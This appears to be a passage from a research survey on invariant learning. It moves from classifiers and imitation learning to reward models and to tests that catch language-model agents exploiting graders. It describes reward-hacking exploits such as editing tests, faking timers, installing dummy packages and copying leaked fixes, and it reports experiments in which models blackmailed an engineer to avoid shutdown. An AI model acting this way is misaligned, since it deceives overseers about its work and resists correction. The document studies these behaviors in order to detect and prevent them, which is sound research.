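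When the environments disagree, the outcome depends on the limits placed on the players' coefficients. Suppose the features are fixed and the only environmental feature has a best coefficient of 2 in one environment and 4 in the other. The first player keeps lowering its coefficient and the second keeps raising its own. If neither coefficient may exceed 10 in size, they stop at −6 and 10, and the average is 2. If the best coefficients were −4 and 4, the players would stop at −10 and 10, and the average would be zero. In this simple case the game discards a feature whose relation to the label reverses, but keeps one that only varies in strength, such as grass in the two countries with cows. Zhang and colleagues raise a different objection, that the game produces an ensemble of classifiers when the goal is usually a single one, and propose a variant that makes the players agree.

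### Missing environment labels

All of these methods require a record of which environment each example came from. Datasets often lack this record, or the shortcut does not vary across the recorded groups. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, try to recover useful environments from pooled data. They first train a reference model with ERM, then divide the examples into groups so that this model violates IRM's condition as strongly as possible, and finally train an invariant model on those groups.

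On the original Colored MNIST, the reference model relies mostly on color, so the division tends to separate images whose color agrees with the label from those where it doesn't, which is ideal for IRM. But this depends on the reference model having learned the shortcut. In the version with cleaner labels, the reference model would rely mainly on the digit. The same procedure would then tend to separate images by whether the digit agrees with the label, which would make the digit look like the environmental feature.

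This weakness is not specific to one algorithm. *ZIN* (2022) concludes that, in general, pooled data alone are not enough to learn invariance when the environments are not given. Suppose one feature agrees with the label 75% of the time in every environment, while another agrees 90% of the time in half of the data and 60% in the other half, and their errors are independent within each environment. After pooling, both features agree with the label 75% of the time and their errors are still independent, so swapping them leaves the pooled distribution unchanged. No algorithm can tell from the pooled data which feature is invariant, however many examples it has.

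Additional information, such as the time or place at which someone took each photograph, can break the tie. The method in *ZIN* learns a function $\rho$ that uses this information $Z$ to assign examples to environments. For a set of features $X_S$ it minimizes

$$H(Y\mid X_S)+\lambda\big[H(Y\mid X_S)-H(Y\mid X_S,\rho(Z))\big],$$

where $H$ measures the remaining uncertainty about the label. The term in brackets is the uncertainty that knowing the environment would remove, and it is zero for invariant features.

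In the example, suppose $Z$ reveals which half of the data each example came from. The invariant feature alone leaves 0.811 bits of uncertainty and has no penalty. Both features together leave 0.668 bits, but knowing the environment would remove another 0.074, so their penalty is 0.074λ. The invariant feature alone therefore gives the lower total of uncertainty and penalty once λ exceeds about 1.9. The paper proves more generally that, with a large enough λ, any set that includes an environmental feature or leaves out an invariant one has a higher total than the full set of invariant features.

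The result requires $Z$ to meet two conditions. For every environmental feature, there must be some way of dividing the data by $Z$ so that the feature's relation to the label changes between groups, and no such division may exist for the invariant features. A camera's location could meet both conditions, but a second annotator's opinion of what the picture shows would not. That opinion predicts the label directly, so dividing the data by it would make even the animal's shape look like an environmental feature.

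## Training agents and reward models to be invariant (2019–2026)

A classifier that relies on grass will mislabel a cow on a beach, but the error doesn't affect which photograph it receives next. An agent's actions partly determine what it observes next, so relying on the wrong feature can lead it into situations unlike any in its training data. From 2019 on, researchers studied this problem in agents that imitate experts, then tried to build invariance into the training of agents and, later, of the reward models used to train language models. These methods usually beat ordinary training in their inventors' experiments, though IRM's own penalty seldom helped. In the best-known example of an agent learning the wrong goal, slightly more varied training data helped a great deal without any invariance method.

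### Causal confusion

In imitation learning, an agent learns from recordings of an expert. The simplest version, behavioral cloning, trains a network to predict the expert's action from what the expert observed. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates how this can fail with a car whose dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light predicts braking almost perfectly. But a network that brakes only when the light is on will never start to brake, because the light stays off until the car brakes. A network that can't see the dashboard drives better, because it has to learn to respond to pedestrians.

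Causal confusion means relying on something that accompanies the expert's action but does not cause it. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) describes the error as mistaking an observation for an intervention. The probability of braking given that the light is on is close to 1. If someone switches the light on by hand, written $do(\text{light on})$, the driver is no more likely to brake than before:

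$$P(\text{brake}\mid do(\text{light on}))=P(\text{brake}).$$

To reproduce the problem, de Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the input in five simulated control tasks and video games. Experts often repeat an action, so the previous action predicts the next one well. With or without this input, the networks had almost no error on held-out recordings. When the networks acted for themselves, those given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the others, or never did. In the game Pong, these networks had the lower prediction error and still scored worse. Validation on held-out recordings is therefore as misleading here as training-domain validation was on Colored MNIST.

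Wang, Devin and colleagues (2019) found similar results in a driving study using the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A network that also received the car's recent path predicted the expert's actions better than one that did not. But it drove about half as far (144.9 against 269.0), needed more than twice as many interventions (2.94 against 1.30) and had about twice as many collisions (6.49 against 3.38).

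De Haan and colleagues propose finding the true causes by experiment. They train a single network on randomly chosen subsets of the input features, so that it can act on any subset. The agent then plays episodes with different subsets, and a linear regression estimates how much each feature adds to the total reward. For Pong, they compressed each image to 30 features, which gives about a billion subsets but only 30 weights to estimate. On the two simplest control tasks, the method found the correct causes within tens of episodes. It needs either a reward or an expert to consult. It also needs features that separate causes from by-products, as does the search over subsets in invariant causal prediction. The results got worse when the researchers mixed the features in one task by rotating them.

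In these experiments, the researchers added the misleading variable themselves. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) studies a common case that arises without this intervention, in which an agent infers the previous action from its recent observations and repeats it. According to the robotics paper *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (November 2026), each form of causal confusion has so far needed its own fix, and nobody has shown that any of these fixes transfers to another form. The general remedy, repeatedly asking the expert what to do in the situations the agent gets into, is expensive.

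### Invariant states

De Haan and colleagues worked with one environment at a time, while Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020) compare several in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*. A Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of an agent's task, consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. In a block MDP, the agent sees observations instead of states, and each observation can come from only one state. An environment is one way of turning states into observations, such as a camera angle or a background color. The states, transition probabilities and rewards are the same in every environment, and the method looks for features that capture them.

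These features must include more than the direct causes of the reward. In a task where the agent balances a pole on a cart, the reward depends on the cart's position and the pole's angle. But an agent that plans ahead also needs their velocities, which determine the next position and angle. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the right set of features contains all direct and indirect causes of the reward. When the variables are given, they find this set by applying invariant causal prediction repeatedly, first to the reward and then to each cause it finds.

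One method for images trains a network to predict rewards and future observations while preventing a second network from identifying the environment from the features. This is a stronger requirement than IRM's, because the features must have the same distribution in every environment. If the agent falls over more often in one environment than in another, even features that describe its true state violate the requirement.

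In a linear test with three training environments, the method dropped an irrelevant variable and had no error in new environments, while ordinary regression's error could grow without limit. The researchers then used two training environments with different background colors to predict the motion of a simulated running animal. Their method predicted better against new backgrounds than a model trained on the pooled data. IRM's error started much higher and fell very slowly. The researchers call IRM "very brittle to tune in practice".

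They also trained an agent to swing up and balance a pole. Its input included extra copies of the state variables, multiplied by 1 in one training environment, by 2 in the other and by 3 in the test. The true variables had a little added noise, which encouraged the agent to rely on the copies. The new method lost much less performance in the test environment than ordinary training or IRM did.

### Invariant policies

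In *Invariant Policy Optimization*, Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar (2020) apply IRM's constraint to the agent's policy, the rule the agent uses to choose actions. They look for features on which a single policy earns the highest possible reward in every training environment. To do this, they adapt IRM games by replacing each environment's classifier with a policy.

Their clearest test is a linear control task with 20 state variables. The agent receives 20 useful measurements and 1,000 distracting ones, which are also computed from the state but differently in each environment. The table gives the average cost in a new environment (lower is better).

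| Method | 2 training environments | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, one layer | 97.7 | 78.6 | 68.8 |
| Ordinary training, two layers | 86.2 | 64.5 | 51.4 |
| Invariant policy | 78.8 | 52.3 | 43.2 |
| Best policy with full knowledge of the state | 32.1 | 32.1 | 32.1 |

The invariant policy had the lowest cost each time. But a two-layer policy trained the ordinary way on ten environments did about as well as the invariant policy trained on five, so adding environments can be an alternative to changing the training method.

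The invariance constraint probably does not explain the gain. A policy that ignores the distractors is optimal in every environment, so it also minimizes the pooled cost. Ordinary training and the invariant method therefore have the same set of optimal solutions. With so few environments, that set also includes policies that use the distractors. Each added environment rules out up to 20 of the 1,000 directions in which a policy could use them, so ruling out all of them would take about 51 environments. If training converged, the methods differ only in which optimal solution they reach.

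In the second experiment, an agent used a key to open a door and reach a goal. It trained with red and green keys in 48 room layouts and was tested with gray keys. The average reward was 0.85 for the invariant policy and 0.80 for ordinary training. This difference is small given the variation between runs, although the invariant policy's results were much more consistent. Color did not indicate the right action in training, so the experiment tests how the agent handles an unfamiliar color, not whether it avoids a shortcut.

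In the third experiment, a robot learned to open doors in two training environments, with hinge friction of 0 and 0.1. At a friction of 1.5, the invariant policy opened 81.0% of doors and the ordinary one 78.2%, a difference again well within the variation between runs. But the invariant policy learned to hook the handle in all five runs, while in three of five runs the ordinary policy learned to use the outside of the hook, which works less well on stiff doors.

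### Invariant imitation

An imitator with no access to the real task cannot run the experiments that de Haan and colleagues propose. *Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies* (Bica, Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2021) addresses this case using recordings of expert decisions from several environments, such as different hospitals. The method assumes that these decisions depend on hidden features whose distribution, dynamics and relation to the action are the same in every environment. It separates these features from environment-specific ones and bases the policy only on the former. It also learns to predict the result of each action, and penalizes actions that lead to situations the expert rarely encountered.

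Their medical experiment resembles Colored MNIST. The task was to predict when doctors would put intensive-care patients on a ventilator. The researchers added variables that matched the doctors' decision 10% of the time in one training environment and 20% in the other, so predicting the opposite of such a variable was right 90% and 80% of the time. In the test environment, the variables matched the decision 80% of the time, so the same rule would be right only 20% of the time. The table gives the percentage of decisions predicted correctly in the test environment. Each of the first four methods appears with and without the IRMv1 penalty.

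| Method | Without IRMv1 | With IRMv1 |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioral cloning | 78.3 | 79.1 |
| Cloning with regularized rewards | 79.0 | 78.9 |
| Matching the expert's distribution of situations and actions | 79.4 | 76.6 |
| Cloning with a model of the expert's situations | 78.6 | 78.1 |
| Invariant causal imitation | 85.5 | – |

The new method scored about six points higher than the best alternative. IRMv1 improved only behavioral cloning, by less than a point. On four simulated control tasks and games, again with two training environments, the penalty generally did not help and made training less stable.

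The new method's advantage depends on a demanding assumption, which fails if one hospital admits sicker patients than another. Severity of illness is then distributed differently between the two hospitals, and the method could discard it even though it is a legitimate cause of the decision.

### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, avoids obstacles and collects a coin at the far right. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced it to test whether agents could handle new levels. Langosco, Koch and colleagues used it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) to study which goal an agent learns. They trained an agent on 100,000 levels with the coin at the far right, then tested it with the coin in random places. The agent still avoided obstacles skillfully, but it usually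 ran past the coin to the end of the level.

They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but acts as if it had a different goal. The reward was correct, since the agent received it only for the coin. But in training, "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward, and "go right" was apparently easier for the agent to learn. To check that the agent was not heading for the wall beside the coin, the researchers made the wall permeable. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept going right.

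*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) reports figures for a similar experiment. A conventionally trained agent collected the coin in 59.1% of levels where it was placed randomly, compared with 55.5% for a simple rule that always moves right. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding obstacles.

Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin at random in some of the training levels. Changing just 2% of levels made the agent far more likely to go for the coin in the test, and changing more helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. More variation was necessary in a maze where the reward, a piece of cheese, was always in or near the upper right corner. The agent kept heading for the corner until the cheese could appear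 over quite a large area.

Ordinary training worked here because, once going for the coin and going right differ in a few levels, going for the coin earns more reward. The coin is also fully informative, unlike the digit in Colored MNIST. Memorizing about 2,000 exceptions, each in a different level, is also harder than memorizing a few cows on beaches, as a classifier might.

Langosco and colleagues suggested that methods for learning invariant predictors might help, but did not test any. When the coin is always at the end, both goals fit every level equally well, so such methods would have nothing to compare. Armstrong and colleagues avoided this problem by using extra information. Their company's proprietary method used unlabeled images from 50 test levels to form two hypotheses about the reward, and a person chose between them. After further training on the chosen hypothesis, the agent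 collected the coin in 71.7% of levels. An agent that pursued both hypotheses, without a person choosing, collected it in 65.4%.

### Whether scale removes causal confusion

The CoinRun results suggest that enough varied data might make special methods unnecessary. Large language models learn from far more varied data than any game provides, but causal confusion can arguably persist even then because of hidden differences between environments.

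Suppose readers at one site prefer the longer of two equally accurate answers 90% of the time, and readers at another site do so 40% of the time. If a model trains on equal amounts of data from both and cannot tell them apart, its best estimate for either site is 65%. More data from the same mix won't change that estimate, so the model will keep favoring long answers at the second site, where most readers prefer short ones. Including data from the second site helps enough only if the mix of sites in training matches the mix where the model is used. Recording which site each example came from would solve the problem, but text collected from the internet rarely includes this information.

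The problem may get worse when a model trained to predict text is used as an agent. People wrote its training text, and they often knew things the text does not mention. When the model acts, its input also includes its own earlier outputs. If it treats an early mistake as evidence of what a knowledgeable writer believed, it can make further mistakes, much as the copycat agent repeats its last action.

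One reply is that a large model can infer the hidden difference. If the two sites' readers phrase their questions differently, the model can learn to predict 90% for one style and 40% for the other. Text also contains many causal explanations and reports of experiments, from which a model could learn what an intervention would do without performing one, as people do when they learn most of their science. This reply is plausible where the text contains such clues, but where the clues are missing, more data of the same kind cannot supply them.

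An agent can also correct such confusion by acting, but only if it or its designers change the relevant factor. An agent that switches on the brake light and sees that nothing else changes has direct evidence that the light doesn't cause braking. The CoinRun agent practiced for 200 million time steps and still learned the wrong goal, because none of its actions could move the coin. Further training in a new environment may also replace one shortcut with another, and an agent's actions can change its surroundings faster than anyone can retrain it.

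Evidence from robotics suggests that broad training has not been enough so far. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* reports that general-purpose robot policies can tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction, and calls this family of problems a "standing hazard" of imitation learning. In one type of controller it discusses, the input already contains part of the correct output. Copying that part solves the training problem exactly, so no amount of data would remove the shortcut. These findings don't settle the question for language models, which learn from much more data of a different kind.

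### Reward models that ignore length and style

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a network that scores answers. The reward model learns from pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one. If people tend to prefer longer answers, it may learn to reward length itself, and the language model then learns to write longer answers. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes an earlier study of three robot tasks in which reward models trained on preferences were causally confused even when they had many comparisons to learn from.

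Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, sort answers into groups by length, which play the role of environments, and penalize differences in how the rewards are distributed between groups. If $y_w$ is the preferred answer to a prompt $x$ and $y_l$ the other one, the reward model $r$ minimizes

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big]+\lambda\sum_{m,m'}\mathrm{MMD}(P_m,P_{m'}).$$

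The first term is the ordinary training loss, in which $\sigma$ turns a difference in scores into a probability. $P_m$ is the distribution of rewards in group $m$, and maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how much two distributions differ.

If longer answers to hard questions really are better on average, this penalty would count against a reward model that scored them correctly. A variant applies the penalty separately to preferred and rejected answers, which allows longer answers to receive higher rewards overall if people prefer them more often. The penalty can also miss a dependence on length. A model that raises the scores of long answers to one kind of question and lowers them for another could have the same distribution of rewards in every group. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their condition is necessary for invariance but not sufficient.

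In one experiment, they made flattery a shortcut for predicting which response was preferred. Each prompt included the user's uncertain but correct answer. They added "Yes, you are right" to the preferred response in 80% of pairs and to the rejected one in the other 20%. A model that relied only on this phrase would therefore be right 80% of the time. They report that their method reduced this bias, as well as biases toward length and misleading concepts and against demographic groups.

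Wang and colleagues' method requires naming each feature that the reward model should ignore. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, start from the features that should matter. A language model lists qualities such as accuracy and relevance, then rewrites answers to improve or worsen one of those qualities. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. It also learns to score two answers equally when both are attached to an unrelated question. Since neither answer is relevant to that question, differences in length or style should not affect the score.

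This raised average accuracy by up to 5.4% over ordinary training methods on RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models pick the better answer, with gains of up to 13.2% on safety questions and 7.2% on reasoning. The reward model also did better at picking the best of many candidate answers, where an unusual shortcut is more likely to appear. But the approach depends on the language model listing the right qualities and changing only one at a time. A reward model that learns to ignore style in irrelevant answers also may not ignore it in relevant ones.

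*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes a reward model, CausalRM, that separates features that should affect the reward from those that should not. On mathematical problems, its average reward was almost the same for short and long answers, with a standard deviation of 0.03 across length groups. Its scores depended much less on length and flattery than those of the reward models it was compared with. The length test used only answers that people had preferred, so differences in quality are less likely to explain differences in reward. However, a constant reward across lengths does not show that the model recognizes good answers.

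In all three methods, people or a language model decide what should count, whereas IRM was meant to discover this by comparing environments. Those environments are often missing for language models. Ordinary datasets do not group reasoning problems by shared logic, so *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation* (Cheng et al., 2026) constructs such groups to use as environments.

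*Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) raises the further difficulty that rewards are more reliable in some contexts than in others. A program can check the answer to a multiple-choice question, but an open-ended answer usually needs a reward model, which a language model can learn to exploit. IRM treats the labels from every environment as equally trustworthy. If the reward favors flattery in one context and accuracy in another, requiring the same behavior in both does not determine which the model should learn.

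## Testing for exploits by changing the environment (2025–2026)

A developer can remove a defect from an agent's environment and see whether the agent still succeeds, instead of training the agent to ignore the defect. Since 2025, researchers have tested language models this way on puzzles, programming tasks and written answers, and have caught many exploits. Each of IRM's failures has a counterpart in these tests. But testers have advantages over IRM, because they choose what to change, often know what the defect is, and only have to judge one agent's behavior.

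### The invariance test

An invariance test runs the same agent in an original environment and a patched one, and compares the results. For example, an agent has to repair a program, and the grader runs tests that the agent can edit. The agent could fix the program or rewrite the tests so that they always pass. In the patched environment, the grader restores the original tests before running them. The instructions, the program and the agent's tools stay the same.

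A patch is clean if the exploit no longer yields any reward and every legitimate strategy yields the same reward as before. An honest agent then has the same expected score before and after the patch, so a real drop in an agent's score must come from losing the exploit.

The score may hardly drop even if the agent does use the exploit, because an agent can adapt. Let $h$ be the share of original runs in which it uses the exploit, always successfully, and let $q$ be the share of those cases that it solves honestly once the exploit is gone. If nothing else changes, the scores in the original and patched environments differ by

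$$S_0-S_1=h\,(1-q).$$

If an agent uses the exploit in 60% of runs, removing the exploit lowers its score by 48 points if it can solve 20% of those cases honestly, but by only 3 points if it can solve 95%. Comparing scores is therefore a weaker test for exploit use when the agent is better at the real task.

Testers can avoid this problem by comparing behavior, such as whether the agent edited the tests. They can also grade the same output with both the original grader and a patched one, which gives the agent no chance to adapt. Grading twice detects only exploits of defects in the grader, because a solution copied from a leak passes the patched grader too.

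### Grading one output twice

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave language models descriptions of trains, each labeled eastbound or westbound, and asked for a rule that explains the labels. A good answer might be "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The original grader checks only whether the rule labels the given trains correctly, so a list of the eastbound trains' names also passes. The patched grader applies the same answer to the same trains under new names, so the list fails while the rule about red cars still passes.

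The table gives the number of answers that passed the original grader and failed the patched one.

| Model | 500 easier tasks | 500 harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 1 | 82 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 0 | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 37 | 331 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 3 | 10 |

Ten other models produced no such answers. Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, which all the models in the table probably went through. But two other models with this training took no shortcuts, so the training doesn't always lead to them.

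Helff and colleagues found stronger evidence in a controlled experiment, where they trained two copies of a small model, one with each grader. In the copy trained with the original grader, the two graders' scores began to diverge about halfway through training, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. In the other copy, the gap stayed near zero. The defect in the grader therefore caused the shortcut. The patched grader could still miss other shortcuts. For example, an answer that listed each eastbound train by its unique combination of colors and lengths would pass whatever names were used.

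*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar comparison into an arithmetic puzzle. A model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, such as 3 × 5 + 7 = 22. The puzzle and the test are in separate files, and the model can rewrite both. One score records whether the test passes, and a second, hidden score records whether the answer solves the original puzzle. A model that passes the test without solving the original puzzle has used an exploit.

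Khalifa and colleagues first trained models on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, 1.2% of which contained exploits. They then used reinforcement learning that rewarded only passing the test. One seven-billion-parameter model ended up using exploits in 96% of its answers.

### Changing the format of an answer

Where a language model grades written answers, there may be no exact check to compare with. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, instead change the answer. They alter its format while keeping the content, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet points, and alter its content while keeping the format. If $\Delta_{\text{fmt}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{cnt}}$ are the average drops in the score, they flag an answer when

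$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{fmt}}}{\Delta_{\text{fmt}}+\Delta_{\text{cnt}}}$$

exceeds a threshold of about 0.6. In their example of a good answer, the drops are 0.08 and 0.15, which gives a ratio of about 0.35. The content changes include paraphrases, which should not affect quality much, so $\Delta_{\text{cnt}}$ is a rough measure of how much the content matters.

On 1,200 human-labeled examples, 74.2% of the system's alarms were correct, and it caught 78.6% of gaming cases. The system also tracks how closely the grader agrees with people and checks for invalid reasoning. Removing the format and content changes lowered a combined measure of accuracy from 0.734 to 0.694, so those changes account for only part of the system's success.

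Akter and colleagues also report 78.4% precision and 81.7% recall on 2,156 labeled episodes of agents in games and simulated control tasks. These figures probably do not measure an invariance test. An earlier version of the work, *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025), reported the same figures for the same number of episodes. There, they came from six detectors that looked for unusual rewards and actions without changing the environment.

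### Planting defects

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* plants defects in a simulated file system around text-based games such as Wordle and Sudoku. Depending on the game, the files may contain the solution, code with a usable bug, or the opponent's instructions, which the agent can read or change. Software flags any use of these defects, so the test compares behavior and doesn't rely on a drop in score to detect exploits.

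Twelve models played 21 games, with five series of three games each. On average, a model used a planted defect in 17.2% of its series. In separate experiments with five models, harder games generally led to more exploits. Explicitly forbidding exploits reduced but did not eliminate them. In series of ten Wordle games, some models needed several games to find the exploit, then almost always used it again. A test that gives a model only one fresh attempt could therefore miss the exploit.

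Not every flag indicates cheating, since an agent may open a file while exploring. The method also assumes the original game has no defects.

### Several defects at once

The theorems on IRM are about classifiers, so applying them to agents is an argument by analogy. Direct evidence for the analogy is stronger for some failures than for others.

In the linear case, two environmental features could combine into one that looked invariant in two environments, and only a third exposed it. An agent with two defects to exploit can pass in a similar way. Imagine one that uses whichever defect is available and can honestly solve 40% of the tasks:

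| Environment | First defect | Second defect | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Open | Open | 90% |
| First patch | Closed | Open | 90% |
| Second patch | Open | Closed | 90% |
| Both patches | Closed | Closed | 40% |

Testing each patch separately would suggest that the agent relies on neither defect.

Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, examined 1,968 command-line tasks and found 323 that models could pass without doing the work. Many of the 323 had several independent exploits. In one task, an agent had to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. Models instead installed empty packages with the right names, started a dummy process, or replaced the program that reports the resolutions with a script that printed the expected text. Zhong and colleagues point out that fixing one of these exploits leaves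 the others open.

In *Countdown-Code*, the seven-billion-parameter model nearly always disabled the check in the test file, while a smaller model always changed the target in the puzzle file. Protecting only the test file would have stopped the first exploit but not the second.

Zhong and colleagues respond with a loop of three language models. One attacks the grader, another patches it, and a third checks that legitimate solutions still pass, after which the first attacks the patched grader. On KernelBench, where models write fast programs for graphics processors, the success rate of publicly reported exploits fell from 62% to 0%. On Terminal Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the rate fell only from 50% to 39%.

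*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* and *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a language model, also describe attacking each patched environment again. MiMo's developers continued until their attacking agent found no more exploits, but a stronger attacker might have found some. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had two models look for faulty solutions that would pass the tests of 49 programming tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 found solutions that behaved differently from the reference in 22.4% of the tasks, while the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 found them in 57.8%.

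### Behavior far from the tested cases

Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that looks invariant near the training data but relies on environmental features elsewhere. An agent could likewise behave well in every tested variant and badly in unfamiliar situations. Their theorem does not show that training produces such agents, but Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, found a related effect in language models.

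Researchers tested Claude models in fictional dilemmas, such as one where the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. After training on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well, Claude Sonnet 4's rate of misconduct fell from 22% to 15%. When the training answers also explained the ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. But training on test-like cases did not reduce misconduct in separate automated audits. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which the assistant advised people about their own dilemmas, improved the test results just as much and led to better results on the audits.

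This experiment concerns ethical dilemmas rather than grader defects, so it is only indirect evidence about exploits. But it suggests that a patched environment becomes a poor test once developers have trained on similar ones. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training makes misconduct harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* provides more direct evidence about exploits. The table gives the percentage of series in which a model used each type of planted defect.

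| Model | Hidden solution | Bug in the game | Reading the opponent's instructions | Changing them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 28 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8 | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2 | 8 | 34.3 | 31.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3 | 32 | 25.7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 10 | 28 | 60.0 | 5.7 |

GPT-5.4 would have passed a test that contained only hidden solutions, and Gemini would have looked like the most honest of the five models if the test had contained only bugs.

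A change in the instructions can also hide an exploit. In one experiment, Khalifa and colleagues told a model to use the loophole during training, then removed this instruction for testing. Exploits nearly vanished, although the loophole was still there. This result shows that the behavior depends on the instructions, but not what the model would do if someone closed the loophole. A test without the instruction would also be weak evidence of how a model would behave if it later received a similar one.

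### Equal scores for different reasons

Scalar IRM accepts the false predictor in the two-bit example because two errors cancel. Total scores can similarly hide offsetting changes. If a patched grader rejects ten exploits that the old one accepted, and accepts ten correct solutions that the old one rejected, the agent's score stays the same. Comparing results task by task would reveal all twenty changes. Graders make both kinds of error. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit in which the graders for at least 59.4% of 138 difficult programming tasks rejected correct solutions.

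Reading what the agent did may be more informative than any score. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) tried three ways to catch exploits in programming tasks: hidden tests, a language model judge, and checks for edits to the test files. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, and the hidden tests added very little.

Several reward functions can lead to the same behavior, as *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges, so agents that behave identically may have different goals. In CoinRun, for example, the goals of getting the coin and going right produced the same behavior until researchers moved the coin. *IR³* estimates a reward function that explains how training changed a language model, then searches that function for features linked to known exploits. This provides information that comparing scores does not, but it does not prove that the model has the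 estimated goal.

### Defects that every variant shares

An invariance test shares IRM's blind spot, because it cannot expose a defect that is present in every variant.

All 100 basic KernelBench tasks use the same grader, which measures a program's speed with an ordinary Python function. Zhong and colleagues explain that an agent can replace this function with one that always returns zero, which makes its program appear infinitely fast. A tester has to change the timer to expose this exploit, because it works equally well whichever calculation the task requires.

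*Maco-RL* (2026), a report on training agents, describes similar defects in four sets of programming tasks. Agents found the official fix in the project's version history, or copied the missing code from leftover directories. Comparing these environments with one another would have helped little as long as they all contained a leak.

The shared defect can also be in the grader. In experiments with *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for agents, an agent learned to write increasingly complex code into its actions until the language model grading them accepted wrong answers. Every variant that used this grader would have had the same weakness.

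Akter and colleagues ran their format test on 450 answers that contained confident falsehoods, flattery or invented citations. It caught only 14.2%, 11.7% and 18.3% of these respectively, because changing the layout leaves such faults intact. Tracking the grader's agreement with people caught 67–71%, but this required human judgments rather than just more variants.

### Patches that break honest work

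Several predictors can be invariant at once, and which one is best depends on where people will use it. Whether a strategy counts as an exploit can also depend on the intended environments. A programmer may read a project's history to understand old code, but the same history may contain the official fix. Deleting the whole history would stop an agent from copying the fix, but it could also lower the score of an agent that used only older records. A lower score would show that the agent relied on the history, but not that it cheated. A better change to the environment would remove only the records that reveal the fix.

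Rules are often unclear about such cases. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, the instructions for Wordle do not say whether the agent may read other files.

Even when the intended rules are clear, a patch may reject legitimate work. Rajan had a language model write new tests to block known exploits, and 65 of the 105 tests with a clear result rejected the reference solution. Zhong and colleagues had a similar problem on KernelBench, where they checked patches against a single reference solution for each task. The patches blocked a legitimate function for compiling code because none of the reference solutions used it.

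Comparing behavior can also produce false alarms, because a solution can differ from the reference without being an exploit. Rajan examined 873 solutions that had passed their tests and become training data for an agent. Of these, 169 behaved differently from the reference solution in a case the task described. A language model reviewed the differences and classified more than half (91) as harmless, 60 as wrong and 18 as unclear.

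### Chance differences

Sampling noise affects these tests as it affects IRM, so an honest agent's measured scores will differ a little between the original and patched environments. If the true pass rates are $p_0$ and $p_1$, the number of independent runs needed in each environment is about

$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)\big]}{(p_0-p_1)^2},$$

for a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Telling 80% from 70% takes about 290 runs per environment. Telling 80% from 75% takes about 1,090, while telling 80% from 40% takes only about 20.

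Small tests can detect only heavy reliance on an exploit. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, which ran five series for each of five games, GPT-5.4 used a planted bug in 7 of 25 series (28%) and GPT-5.4 mini in 10 of 25 (40%). This difference could easily be due to chance.

When an exploit is rare but easy to recognize, looking for it directly takes much less data than detecting a drop in the pass rate. If an agent uses the exploit in 2% of runs, 149 runs give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Detecting a two-point drop from a pass rate of 80% would take about 6,500 runs per environment. Testing many patches also creates false alarms, because 20 tests of clean patches at the 5% level would flag an honest agent once on average. Grading the same outputs twice avoids the variation between runs if the graders are consistent.

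### Choosing what to change

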